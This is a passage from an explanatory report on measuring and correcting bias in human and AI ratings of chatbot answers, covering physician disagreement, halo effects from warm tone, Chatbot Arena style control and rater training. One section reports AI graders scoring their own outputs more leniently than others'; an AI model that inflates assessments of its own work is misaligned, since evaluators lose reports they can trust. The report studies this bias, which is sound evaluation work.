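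Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the judgments were "met", two people who ticked at random at that rate would disagree only 35% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore a little under 0.4, where 1 is perfect. HealthBench itself reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, lower than the 77.5% raw agreement found here, probably because its measure gives more weight to the rarer "not met" verdicts.

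The clearest cause of disagreement Borgohain and Mariathas found was missing information. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, at 13.4%. Raters of the missed-dose responses should therefore know which medicine the user takes and have its leaflet in front of them. Each response also needs a third rater so that a majority can settle disagreements, since 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had only two.

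### What raters agree on

Clearer wording seems to help, though the evidence on how much is mixed. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts use four sets of criteria to score 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts' median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on how much practical advice the response gave and 0.76 on whether it tried to explore the other person's experience. Agreement was only 0.29 on whether the response communicated an understanding of that experience, which raters have to infer, whereas they can see advice and questions in the text.

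HealthBench criteria that called for more of a value judgment produced more disagreement, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. The share may be this small because physicians had already agreed on the 34 criteria in that analysis, leaving few as unclear as the worst ones in the empathy study. Rewording a bad criterion is worthwhile, but raters will still disagree about borderline responses.

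Raters can also agree because they share a bias, and a checklist can be easy to apply but measure the wrong thing. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (Jiang, Sun and Chen, 2026), two gastroenterologists used four established instruments to score 120 answers from five recent models, without knowing which model wrote each one. One instrument, the JAMA benchmark, is a checklist covering author, sources, disclosures and date. These are easy to check, but an answer can have all four and still give bad advice. A separate safety analysis found factual inaccuracies in 16 answers and a low safety risk in 7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that higher quality scores did not necessarily mean an answer was accurate or safe.

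### Detecting a halo across criteria

No study from 2026 appears to have directly tested whether people who use a rubric still favour warmer responses. An evaluator can test this with matched pairs by having one group of raters score the warm versions and another score the plain versions, then comparing how often each group ticks each substance criterion. The following figures are invented, with 200 judgments of each version.

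| Criterion | Plain version | Warm version | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to skip the missed dose | 97% | 98% | 1 (−2 to 4) |
| Gives a reason not to take two doses together | 50% | 62% | 12 (2 to 22) |
| Is helpful | 60% | 85% | 25 (17 to 33) |

Every difference should be close to zero. The first criterion passes and the last one fails badly. The second may fail because raters accept "because your health matters" as a reason. Rewording it as "Names a harm that two doses could cause" would exclude that phrase.

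Evaluators can also look for a halo effect by correlating manner and substance scores. The correlation proves little on ordinary responses, but on matched pairs they can subtract the plain version's scores from the warm version's and compare the differences. If the pairs that gain most in manner also gain most in substance, raters are letting one affect the other.

The 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues suggests that such overlap can be strong even among experts. They used the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one criterion's scores that the other criteria can predict. One of the four sets of criteria covers empathy, relevance and fluency, and the factor exceeded 10 for all three, so R² was above 0.9. A reply can easily be fluent without being empathic, so a halo effect may be partly responsible, though good replies may also have been good in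 every respect. The factor also exceeded 10 for eight of the nine criteria in another set, but that overlap is less surprising because the set has separate criteria for whether a reply would make someone feel "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted".

Having different raters score substance and manner helps show why the two scores are correlated. Suppose one rater's manner scores correlate at 0.5 with that rater's own substance scores, but at 0.2 with a second rater's substance scores for the same responses. Much of the first correlation then comes from the first rater carrying an impression from one set of criteria to the other, which splitting the work prevents. The second rater can still be swayed by warmth, because they read the same friendly text, so the matched pairs are still necessary.

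### Scoring manner for its own sake

Some evaluators also need to score manner, for example when a chatbot serves bereaved people. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) shows that manner can be broken into separate criteria. The researchers asked 968 people to support an AI model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job. An AI judge then scored each of the 2,904 conversations on three desirable behaviours (encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding) and three undesirable ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation towards oneself and dismissing emotions).

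The overall score is the sum of the desirable ratings minus the sum of the undesirable ones. Before any coaching, scores ranged from −11 to 12, so the measure distinguished people well. Among participants who then received personal feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who received no feedback. The coach's advice covered the same kinds of behaviour that the judge scored, so participants might merely have learned to satisfy the judge. To check, the researchers asked independent people to choose the more empathic of two conversations, and these people favoured the same changes in behaviour.

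Participants' self-rated empathy was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. Raters should therefore score the words rather than guess whether the writer cares, which is even harder to judge when the writer is a chatbot.

These six behaviours suit conversations in which someone wants to be heard, and an evaluator would have to adapt them for other uses. Someone who asks about a missed dose wants advice, so a response should not lose points for giving it. "Validates emotions" also needs a limit, so that raters don't tick it when a response approves of a plan to double the dose.

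### What a rubric misses

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. Under the eight criteria above, a response would gain no points for asking the excellent question of whether the user has already taken the second tablet, and would lose none for making up a rule about taking the medicine with alcohol. Jiang and colleagues had to add their safety analysis because the standard instruments did not separate quality from safety. An evaluator can include a negative criterion for harmful advice that the other criteria don't cover, and require raters to quote the sentence they object to so that they don't use it to record a general impression. The evaluator can also add a comment box for unexpected merits and use the comments to write criteria for the next evaluation.

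Adding points also treats the criteria as if they were independent. Suppose a response says, "Skip it and take the next dose at the usual time. Taking two is fine too, if you'd rather." It earns 13 points for the first sentence and loses 10 for the second, so its substance score is 3/20, or 0.15. It scores higher than a refusal, even though a patient who follows the second sentence will double the dose. For errors this serious, the evaluator can decide in advance that any response meeting the criterion for one fails.

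Finally, a response can meet every criterion and still be a poor answer, perhaps because it buries the advice under fifteen correct but irrelevant sentences. A separate group of raters can help catch this by giving overall scores, which are not counted in the rubric total. If a response scores well on the rubric but badly overall, or the reverse, someone should read it. The overall raters may have been swayed by its tone, or they may have noticed something the rubric lacks.

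### Why an AI grader is not a neutral substitute

Scoring ten criteria per response takes people a long time, so evaluators often use an AI model instead. A model doesn't get tired and can score consistently. In the 2025 empathy study, an AI judge's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other (0.58). But AI judges have their own biases about manner.

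Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared people and AI judges on 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings, bullet points and bold type and the other in plain prose. Two people, one of them the author, chose the formatted version 57% of the time. The AI judges chose it at these rates:

| Judge | Chose the formatted version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
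| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Two people | 57% |

The human figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Llama's 73% could therefore be close to the rate in a larger group of people, but the rates for the two Gemini models and Claude are well above it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a judge model's preferences match people's, since GPT-4o's happened to match and Gemini's did not.

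Giving the judges a rubric made little difference to how often they agreed with people. On 400 other pairs, Soumik told them to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 before choosing. Agreement with human choices changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. However, the rubric was weak because its criteria were broad and each judge gave its verdict separately, so its verdict didn't have to follow from its scores. The human choices may also have been biased by style, in which case a fairer judge would agree with them less.

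Specific criteria don't remove every bias either. Pombal and colleagues tested whether AI graders favour their own outputs when they judge one criterion at a time. They measured how often each grader marked an unmet criterion as met in its own outputs, then divided this by the same rate for outputs from unrelated models. A grader that didn't favour its own outputs would have a ratio of 1. On programming tasks, where tests establish whether code works, GPT-5's ratio was 20.

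The researchers had no answer key for HealthBench, so they compared each grader with the majority verdict of five models. GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama models showed no such preference. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, so manner scores need the most checking. On another test, a majority vote of several graders from different developers reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

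People and AI graders have also given different scores when both used the same rubric. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an AI grader gave lower scores to teaching assistants' feedback and higher scores to AI feedback than human raters did. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) reports that AI graders may give AI-written medical explanations higher marks for empathy than people do.

An AI grader's average difference from human raters can hide larger differences on individual models. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, the AI grader's scores averaged 0.022 points below one human rater's, but for one of the counsellors they were 0.170 below. An evaluator using an AI grader should have people score a sample from every model being compared, then check the grader's scores against theirs for each model and criterion. The evaluator should also test the grader separately on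 matched pairs.

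## Adjusting ratings statistically for style

Instead of rewriting responses or giving raters a rubric, an evaluator can collect ordinary preferences and correct the scores afterwards. The evaluator measures stylistic features of each response, estimates how strongly each feature is associated with winning, and calculates how the models would compare if their responses matched on those features. This style adjustment takes little work and can be applied to votes cast years ago. It can't garble any advice, because nobody edits the responses. Its weakness is that votes alone don't show why warm responses win.

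### From wins to strength scores

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a positive strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B), so a model three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of the time. The odds of A winning are then s_A / s_B. Taking logarithms, and writing β for ln(s), turns the ratio into a difference:

log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B

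P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

This is a logistic regression. Each comparison is one row, with a column for every model. The model on the left gets +1, the model on the right gets −1, and all the others get 0. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. Fitting the regression means finding the values of β that make the observed votes most probable. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

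Only differences between the βs affect the predictions, so the evaluator fixes one model's score and measures the rest against it. Multiplying β by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts it to Elo points, and win probabilities then follow Elo's formula. Unlike Elo's step-by-step updates, the regression uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

### Adding terms for style

To hold manner equal, the evaluator adds a term for each measured feature:

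log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here z is the difference between the two responses on a feature, such as length, and γ is the change in log-odds per unit of that difference. If longer responses tend to win, γ for length is positive. The length term then accounts for some of a long-winded model's wins, so that model's β falls. The adjusted βs compare models as if every z were 0, with both responses matched in length, formatting and tone.

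The evaluator has to decide how to measure a difference in style between two responses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post that introduced style control to the best-known chatbot leaderboard, divides the difference by the sum of the two values. The post cites length-controlled AlpacaEval (2024) as an earlier use of the technique. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, added length control to correct for AI judges' preference for long answers. It divides the difference by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses the plain difference in tokens (words or pieces of words) for a newer leaderboard.

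The table applies the three formulas to three pairs of responses, assuming a standard deviation of 500 tokens for AlpacaEval's.

| Lengths in tokens | Difference ÷ sum | tanh(difference ÷ SD) | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 2,500 and 500 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2,000 |

LMSYS chose the first formula because it is the only one in which 20 extra tokens count as a large difference between short answers but a trivial one between long answers. The second formula limits the influence of extreme cases. With the third, a single very long response can strongly affect the fit.

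LMSYS then standardizes each feature, so that one unit of z is one standard deviation of that feature's differences. This puts length and the number of bullet lists on a common scale. An evaluator can include tone in the same formula by setting z to 1 if only the left response is warm, −1 if only the right one is, and 0 if both or neither are.

### Two models that differ in warmth

In an invented example, model W writes warmly in 80% of its answers and model P in 20%, independently of each other. Over 1,000 comparisons, only W is warm in 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 640, and only P is warm in 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40.

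| Which answer is warm | Comparisons | W's win rate | W's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only W's | 640 | 62% | 396.8 |
| Only P's | 40 | 38% | 15.2 |
| Both or neither | 320 | 50% | 160.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 57.2% | 572.0 |

Without a term for warmth, β_W − β_P is ln(0.572/0.428) = 0.29, a lead of about 50 Elo points. With one, the equation is

log-odds(W beats P) = (β_W − β_P) + γz

When both answers are warm or neither is, z is 0 and W wins half the time, so β_W − β_P is 0. When only W is warm, z is 1 and the log-odds of W winning are ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, so γ is 0.49. The remaining row confirms this, because W's 38% win rate corresponds to log-odds of −0.49. The adjustment therefore gives W a 50% win rate at equal warmth and attributes W's entire lead to being warm more often.

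### Length and formatting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, a research group, launched it in 2023, and it later became a company called LMArena and then Arena. In 2024, LMSYS added four style features to the regression that turns votes into ratings: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

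| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between equally strong models, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. A one-standard-deviation difference in lists gave an advantage of only about 5 points. When LMSYS did not control for length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient included some of the effect of length. A coefficient for warmth could likewise include the effect of an unmeasured feature.

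Some ranks changed substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

### Tone on Chatbot Arena

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone in April 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five labels. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and the two negative labels ranged from slightly dismissive to angry or sarcastic. The prompt told the model to judge only how the chatbot expressed itself, ignoring the user's messages and how cheerful or grim the subject was. The researchers also counted emoji, and they fitted the regression once with every feature and once with only tone and emoji.

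| Feature | All features | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |

The coefficient for very positive responses is about a third smaller when the regression includes length and formatting. Part of their apparent advantage therefore came from being longer or more heavily formatted. Emoji made almost no difference with or without those controls.

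After the full adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena describes the first two as having strong stylistic and emotional appeal and Claude as more subdued. The adjustment covered all the features at once, so these changes don't show what tone alone contributed.

LMArena also published simple win rates between tones. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and merely positive ones 55% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative responses beat them 54% of the time. LMArena suspects this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

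### Why 0.029 and 64% don't conflict

A win rate of 64% corresponds to log-odds of 0.56, about twenty times the coefficient of 0.029. The two numbers are in different units and compare different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that the adjustment accounted for 95% of the effect.

The standardized coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in z, so it depends on how often the tones differ. In the example of W and P, they differ in 680 of 1,000 comparisons. If each model appears on the left half the time, z has a standard deviation of √0.68, or 0.82, and the standardized coefficient is 0.49 × 0.82 = 0.40. If the tones differed in only 50 comparisons, the standard deviation would be 0.22 and the coefficient 0.11, although raters would still prefer the warm answer 62% of the time.

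Undoing this requires the standard deviations, which LMArena's post does not give. Suppose that 10% of responses were very positive and 70% were neutral. The standard deviations would be about 0.42 and 0.65, and changing a response from neutral to very positive would be worth 0.029/0.42 + 0.026/0.65, or about 0.11, enough to turn an even contest into a 53% win rate. If only 2% of responses were very positive, the same coefficients would imply a 55% win rate.

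The sum uses both coefficients because a tone's effect is informative only relative to the effects of the other tones. Every response has exactly one of the five tone labels, so raising the underlying effect of all five by the same amount would not change any prediction.

Converting the units closes only part of the gap between the two figures. The raw 64% also reflects all the other differences between very positive and neutral responses. The very positive ones may have come from stronger models, and they were probably longer or more formatted. The regression estimates the association with tone after adjusting for such differences, but it can adjust only for those that someone measured, so neither figure is a measure of warmth bias.

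### What Arena adjusts for now

The April 2025 post promised that sentiment control would soon be added to every category of the leaderboard. The full leaderboard history that Arena released in 2026 includes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, each with and without style control, but none is labelled as controlling for sentiment. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style-control information in the company's 2025 release of 140,000 conversations as counts of tokens and formatting. Readers should therefore assume that a style-controlled Arena score adjusts for length and formatting but not for warmth.

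Arena does not apply style control everywhere by default. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has defaulted to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model since August 2025, because response style affects votes differently there.

In May 2026 Arena added two other terms. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons, and in these votes users favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. Correcting for the side of the screen is safer than correcting for style, because the website chooses the side regardless of how good the answer is, whereas the model determines both the style and the quality of its answer.

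Evaluators can run the same code on their own votes. LMArena has published it as *Arena-Rank*, with an example that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard.

### Three explanations for the same votes

The adjustment removed W's lead on the assumption that its warm answers were no better than its plain ones. Suppose instead that whenever either model writes warmly, it also explains what to do if the user has already taken a second tablet, and that raters are indifferent to warmth but choose the answer with the extra advice 62% of the time. The numbers in the table would be the same, but W would deserve its 57.2%, and the adjustment would remove a real advantage of 50 Elo points.

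The error can also go the other way. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. If warm answers are worse and raters notice some of the errors, the votes lost to those errors hide part of the raters' bias toward warmth. The next table gives three explanations that fit the votes equally well, assuming that the effects of tone and advice add together. W's deserved win rate is the rate it would have if raters ignored tone.

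| Warm answers contain | Effect of warmth on log-odds | Effect of the advice on log-odds | W's deserved win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same advice | +0.49 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Better advice | 0 | +0.49 | 57.2% | 50% |
| Worse advice | +0.69 | −0.20 | 47% | 50% |

More votes would not help, because they would only reproduce the first table more precisely. The advice is an unmeasured confounder because it is correlated with warmth and affects the vote but is missing from the regression. Both posts about Arena call their analyses observational for this reason. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better.

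Giving each model its own β deals with part of the problem. If W is a better model, its wins when the tones match will show that. But a model's own warm and plain answers may also differ in more than tone. Refusals are a likely example. "I can't help with that" is neutral in tone and probably loses because it refuses, but the regression would count the loss against neutral tone. An evaluator can reduce this confounding by adding a term for refusals, or by having experts score the substance of a sample of responses and including those scores in the regression.

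If a model is always warm, it has no plain answers to compare with its warm ones, so the regression must estimate the effect of warmth from other models' answers. The adjustment will be wrong for that model if raters find its warmth unusually charming or grating.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analyzed Arena's votes the way an economist would study demand for a product. He used 241,768 comparisons from the summers of 2024 and 2025, slightly more than half of them in English. An AI model classified each response as positive, neutral or negative in sentiment and as assertive, neutral or tentative. His regression included these classifications and each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

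Even with those scores included, users preferred positive responses to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative or tentative ones. This makes it less likely that users preferred positive responses only because more capable models wrote them. But a test score describes a model, not a particular answer, so the possibility in the second row of the table remains.

Caoui counts a pleasant tone as part of what users get from a chatbot, so he doesn't try to remove it as a bias. On questions asking for practical guidance, he attributes about 44% to 47% of the gain in value to users between 2024 and 2025 to features such as tone, readability and formatting.

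### Adjusting for something the model chose

Style is part of how a model answers a question, so changing the style can change the answer. A length-adjusted score estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as its opponent's, but a model that writes longer answers would have to leave something out to match that length. The adjustment may therefore remove credit for the content that made the answers longer. This over-adjustment can happen even when the evaluator has measured everything perfectly.

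For SEAL Showdown, Scale AI collects votes inside a chat application, where users occasionally see two answers to their latest message, one from the model they were already using and one from another. Scale AI's regression controls for length, formatting, the time each answer took to load, and any advantage of the model already in use. Scale AI mentions tone as a possible influence but does not include it in the regression.

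Longer loading times correlated with more votes. The company suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that unobserved confounders could also explain the result. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from 2nd to 7th. With all three controls, it ranked 3rd.

Some of that drop may be unfair. The model reasons during the wait, and Scale AI found that reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on harder questions. Controlling for time is right if users were merely impressed by the delay, but if they preferred those answers because they were better, it penalizes the model for the reasoning that improved them.

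Caoui reached a different view of slowness from Arena's votes. Users liked reasoning models less than other models with equal test scores. He attributes this to their slower responses, although his data do not record response times. The platforms and models differ, so both findings could be true. Both could also be caused by some other difference between reasoning models and other models.

Showdown's control for formatting is easier to defend. Some of OpenAI's models did not consistently produce formatted text when Scale AI called them through OpenAI's API, and the company showed users the raw output. Controlling only for formatting moved o3 from 9th to 5th. Missing bold type is weak evidence of the quality of o3's reasoning. Length is more ambiguous because a much longer response often contains more of value. A response 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000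 tokens shorter won 20%.

Before adjusting for a feature, an evaluator can ask whether the model could have given the same advice without it. A model can nearly always leave out "I really care about you getting this right", but it can't always fit the exceptions and warnings into half the words. Adjusting for expressed sympathy is therefore less likely to remove the effect of substance from the ratings than adjusting for length.

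### When the tone labels are wrong

Even random mistakes by a tone classifier leave considerable bias in the adjusted ratings. Under the first explanation, the advice is always the same and W should win 50% of the time. If the classifier mislabels one answer in ten, the estimated effect of warmth falls from 0.49 to 0.33 and W's adjusted win rate is 53.4%, so nearly half of its undeserved lead remains. W is usually warm, so when the classifier misses the warmth in some of its answers, the regression attributes the resulting wins to W itself and gives it a higher β.

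LMArena's post reports no accuracy figure for its tone classifier. For the AI models that sort users' questions into categories, the company has published accuracy figures of 73% to 97%, measured against the combined labels from four larger models. When LMArena replaced one of these classifiers with a stricter one, the share of questions labelled as instruction-following dropped substantially. Replacing the tone classifier could similarly change the scores, even if the votes stayed the same.

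Systematic mistakes are worse, especially when the classifier confuses tone with substance. In LMArena's example of a very negative response, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt, but it is negative mostly because it correctly rejects a false premise. In the example of a merely negative response, the chatbot scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail and then gets a simple puzzle about brothers and sisters wrong. If such a response loses, the wrong answer is enough to explain the loss.

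Caoui's categories also overlap with substance. One of his examples of negative sentiment is "this is a terrible idea", which is a judgment about a plan. Users may therefore dislike negative responses partly because they dislike hearing that they are wrong. Adjusting for this label would partly correct for sycophancy, which might be welcome, but it would also remove credit for deserved praise. His tentative category includes "I don't know", which may be honest doubt or a failure to answer.

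The classifier should use the same written rules for separating manner from substance as the other methods. Two people can then label a few hundred responses without seeing the classifier's labels. The evaluator should compute the classifier's error rate against their labels separately for each model, because if it misses one model's dry humour but detects another's exclamation marks, the adjustment will correct only the second model's ratings.

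### Preferences that change with the task

Using a single γ assumes that warmth has the same effect on every question. Suppose warmth adds 0.8 to the log-odds when people ask for personal advice and nothing when they ask for code. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the regression will estimate γ at around 0.4. The adjustment then takes about 70 Elo points on coding questions from a model that is warm only when it writes code, even though it gained nothing from its warmth, and removes only half of the undeserved advantage of a model that is warm only when it gives advice.

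Real preferences do vary this much for some features. Caoui found that complex language helped responses to technical questions but hurt most responses that gave practical guidance. A single average coefficient for such a feature could be close to zero and hide two sizeable effects. Preferences about tone also vary, since an insult that wins on the roast requests on Arena would lose on almost any other request.

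The evaluator can fit a separate coefficient for each kind of question, but each coefficient is then estimated from fewer votes. The categories have to be based on the question alone. If they depended on the answers, a model's style could change which category it was placed in.

### What randomizing tone would settle

The three explanations for W's lead differ in what warmth does when the advice stays the same. An evaluator can test this by randomly assigning which version in a matched pair each rater sees, so that warmth doesn't depend on which model wrote the response or how good its advice was. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, but the analysis of tone a year later was still observational. Cheng and colleagues randomized tone and found no significant overall effect on ratings of single replies.

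The result can improve the adjustment as well as test it. Suppose W and P's raters see randomized pairs and choose the warm version 54% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.16. The evaluator can fix γ at 0.16 in the regression and estimate only the βs. W's adjusted win rate is then about 55%. Warmth bias accounts for a little over 2 of the 7.2 points by which W's unadjusted win rate exceeds 50%, and the rest reflects something else about the answers.

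Randomization can't show whether that remainder is good advice or another bias, such as one towards length. It also measures only how one rewriter's warmth affects one group of raters.

### How much warmth bias the adjustment removes

The analyses of Arena and Showdown do not establish what share of warmth bias a style adjustment removes. They do show that on Arena, positive tone was associated with winning even after the researchers controlled for the model, length and formatting, and that some ranks changed when they held tone and the other features equal. Grok-3's drop shows that the adjustment had an effect, but without a separate measure of quality, nobody can say whether its new rank was more accurate. The smaller coefficients in LMArena's full regression show that the estimated effect of tone depends on which other features the regression includes, but they don't measure how much bias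 was removed.

An evaluator who has matched pairs can calculate the share. The adjustment subtracts γ from the log-odds of the warm version winning, so by the earlier definition,

bias removed = γ / log-odds(w)

where w is the warm version's win rate on matched pairs and γ is the effect of a full switch from plain to warm, not of one standard deviation. The regression for W and P gave a γ of 0.49. If the warm version wins 64% of matched pairs, the adjustment removes 85% of the bias. If it wins 54%, the figure is about 305%, which means that the adjustment overcorrects and penalizes warm models by twice the size of the original bias.

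Planted-error pairs are less useful here than for rewriting. If each error appears in both warm and plain responses, the adjustment lowers the log-odds of a correct choice when the correct response is warm and raises them by the same amount when it is plain. These changes cancel on average, so the measured signal lost is zero even when the adjustment has removed real differences in quality from the leaderboard. That loss occurs only on ordinary responses, where warmth and good advice may go together. To detect it, the evaluator can have experts score the substance of a random sample of each model's ordinary responses and check whether the raw or adjusted ranking agrees better with their scores.

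## Training and instructing raters

The fourth method changes how raters judge, without editing the responses or correcting the votes afterwards. The easiest version is a warning that friendly wording can sway a score. Error training teaches raters to recognize the halo effect and other common mistakes. In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on examples that experts have scored, and learn where their own scores differ and why. Required steps make raters complete a task, such as checking each claim, before they can enter a score. Most of the evidence comes from research on job performance, in which people typically watch videotapes of managers or lecturers and rate them on several qualities.

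### Warnings

An evaluator can warn raters about tone by adding a sentence or two to the instructions, such as "Some responses are friendlier than others. Friendliness should neither raise nor lower your score for safety." The words "nor lower" matter because raters who are warned only against being charmed may give friendly responses lower scores.

Research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt that warnings work reliably. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined experiments in which people learned that someone was about to try to persuade them. When the topic mattered less to them, people who had been warned moved towards the speaker's position before hearing the argument, presumably to avoid seeming gullible later. Raters who judge answers to strangers' questions may not feel very involved either. In *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, Wetzel,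 Wilson and Kort (1981) concluded that warning people about the halo effect does not protect them from it.

One likely reason is that people can't feel the bias, as Nisbett and Wilson found with the warm and cold instructor. A rater who has read a warning knows they may need to correct their rating but has to guess by how much.

### Training against rating errors

In error training, a trainer defines the common mistakes, shows what they look like on a score sheet and has raters practise spotting them. These mistakes usually include halo, leniency (marking everyone too high) and central tendency (avoiding both ends of the scale). *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) says that trainers may counter halo by telling raters to look for both good and bad features and to avoid forming an overall impression. For AI responses, the trainer could show a sheet on which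 every friendly response has top marks on every criterion.

Early results from rater training looked good. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014) describes a 1978 experiment by Bernardin in which 80 students rated their college instructors after an hour of error training, five minutes of it, or none. The more training they had, the less halo and leniency their ratings showed.

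Bernardin and Pence (1980) then tested whether such ratings were more accurate. They randomly assigned 72 students to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training. Each student rated two instructors on 13 qualities, using a seven-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of an independent group. The students with error training showed less halo and leniency, but their ratings were significantly less accurate than those of both other groups. As Raczynski points out, Bernardin and Pence don't explain what qualified the independent group, so "accurate" here means only that the students' ratings agreed with that group's.

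Other experiments found no such harm, but no benefit to accuracy either. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), Borman gave some of his 123 raters a more practical course, with videotaped examples and discussion, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (1983), Pulakos found that error training reduced halo among her 108 raters without affecting accuracy.

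### Why less halo can mean less accuracy

Scores for two qualities can be correlated because the qualities occur together (true halo) or because the rater's general impression influenced both scores (illusory halo). For example, someone who consults the medication leaflet while writing about a missed dose will probably write an answer that is both accurate and complete. A rater who gives that answer top marks for both is right, but the scores show the same pattern that error training warns against.

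In the following invented example, experts and one rater score four responses from 1 to 5 for accuracy and then for completeness.

| Response | Experts | Rater before error training | Rater after error training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Correlation between the two qualities** | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
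| **Average distance from the experts** | – | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At first, the rater's two scores always matched, which showed a slight halo effect. After training, the two scores differed more often and the halo effect disappeared, but the rater's scores were three times as far from the experts' scores as before.

Measures of halo are poor indicators of rating quality. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* pooled 10 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between accuracy and measures of halo, leniency and use of a narrow range of scores. *Nature and consequences of halo error* recommends that applied researchers stop using halo measures to judge an intervention until they can better distinguish true from illusory halo.

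Halo from warmth may still be a problem. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely. The results suggested that raters overestimate correlations only when the true ones are small. The true correlation between warmth and accuracy is probably small, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models could be less accurate. But evaluators should look for this bias with matched pairs and planted errors, where the right answer is known, rather than train raters to produce scores that look independent.

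### Practice with agreed scores

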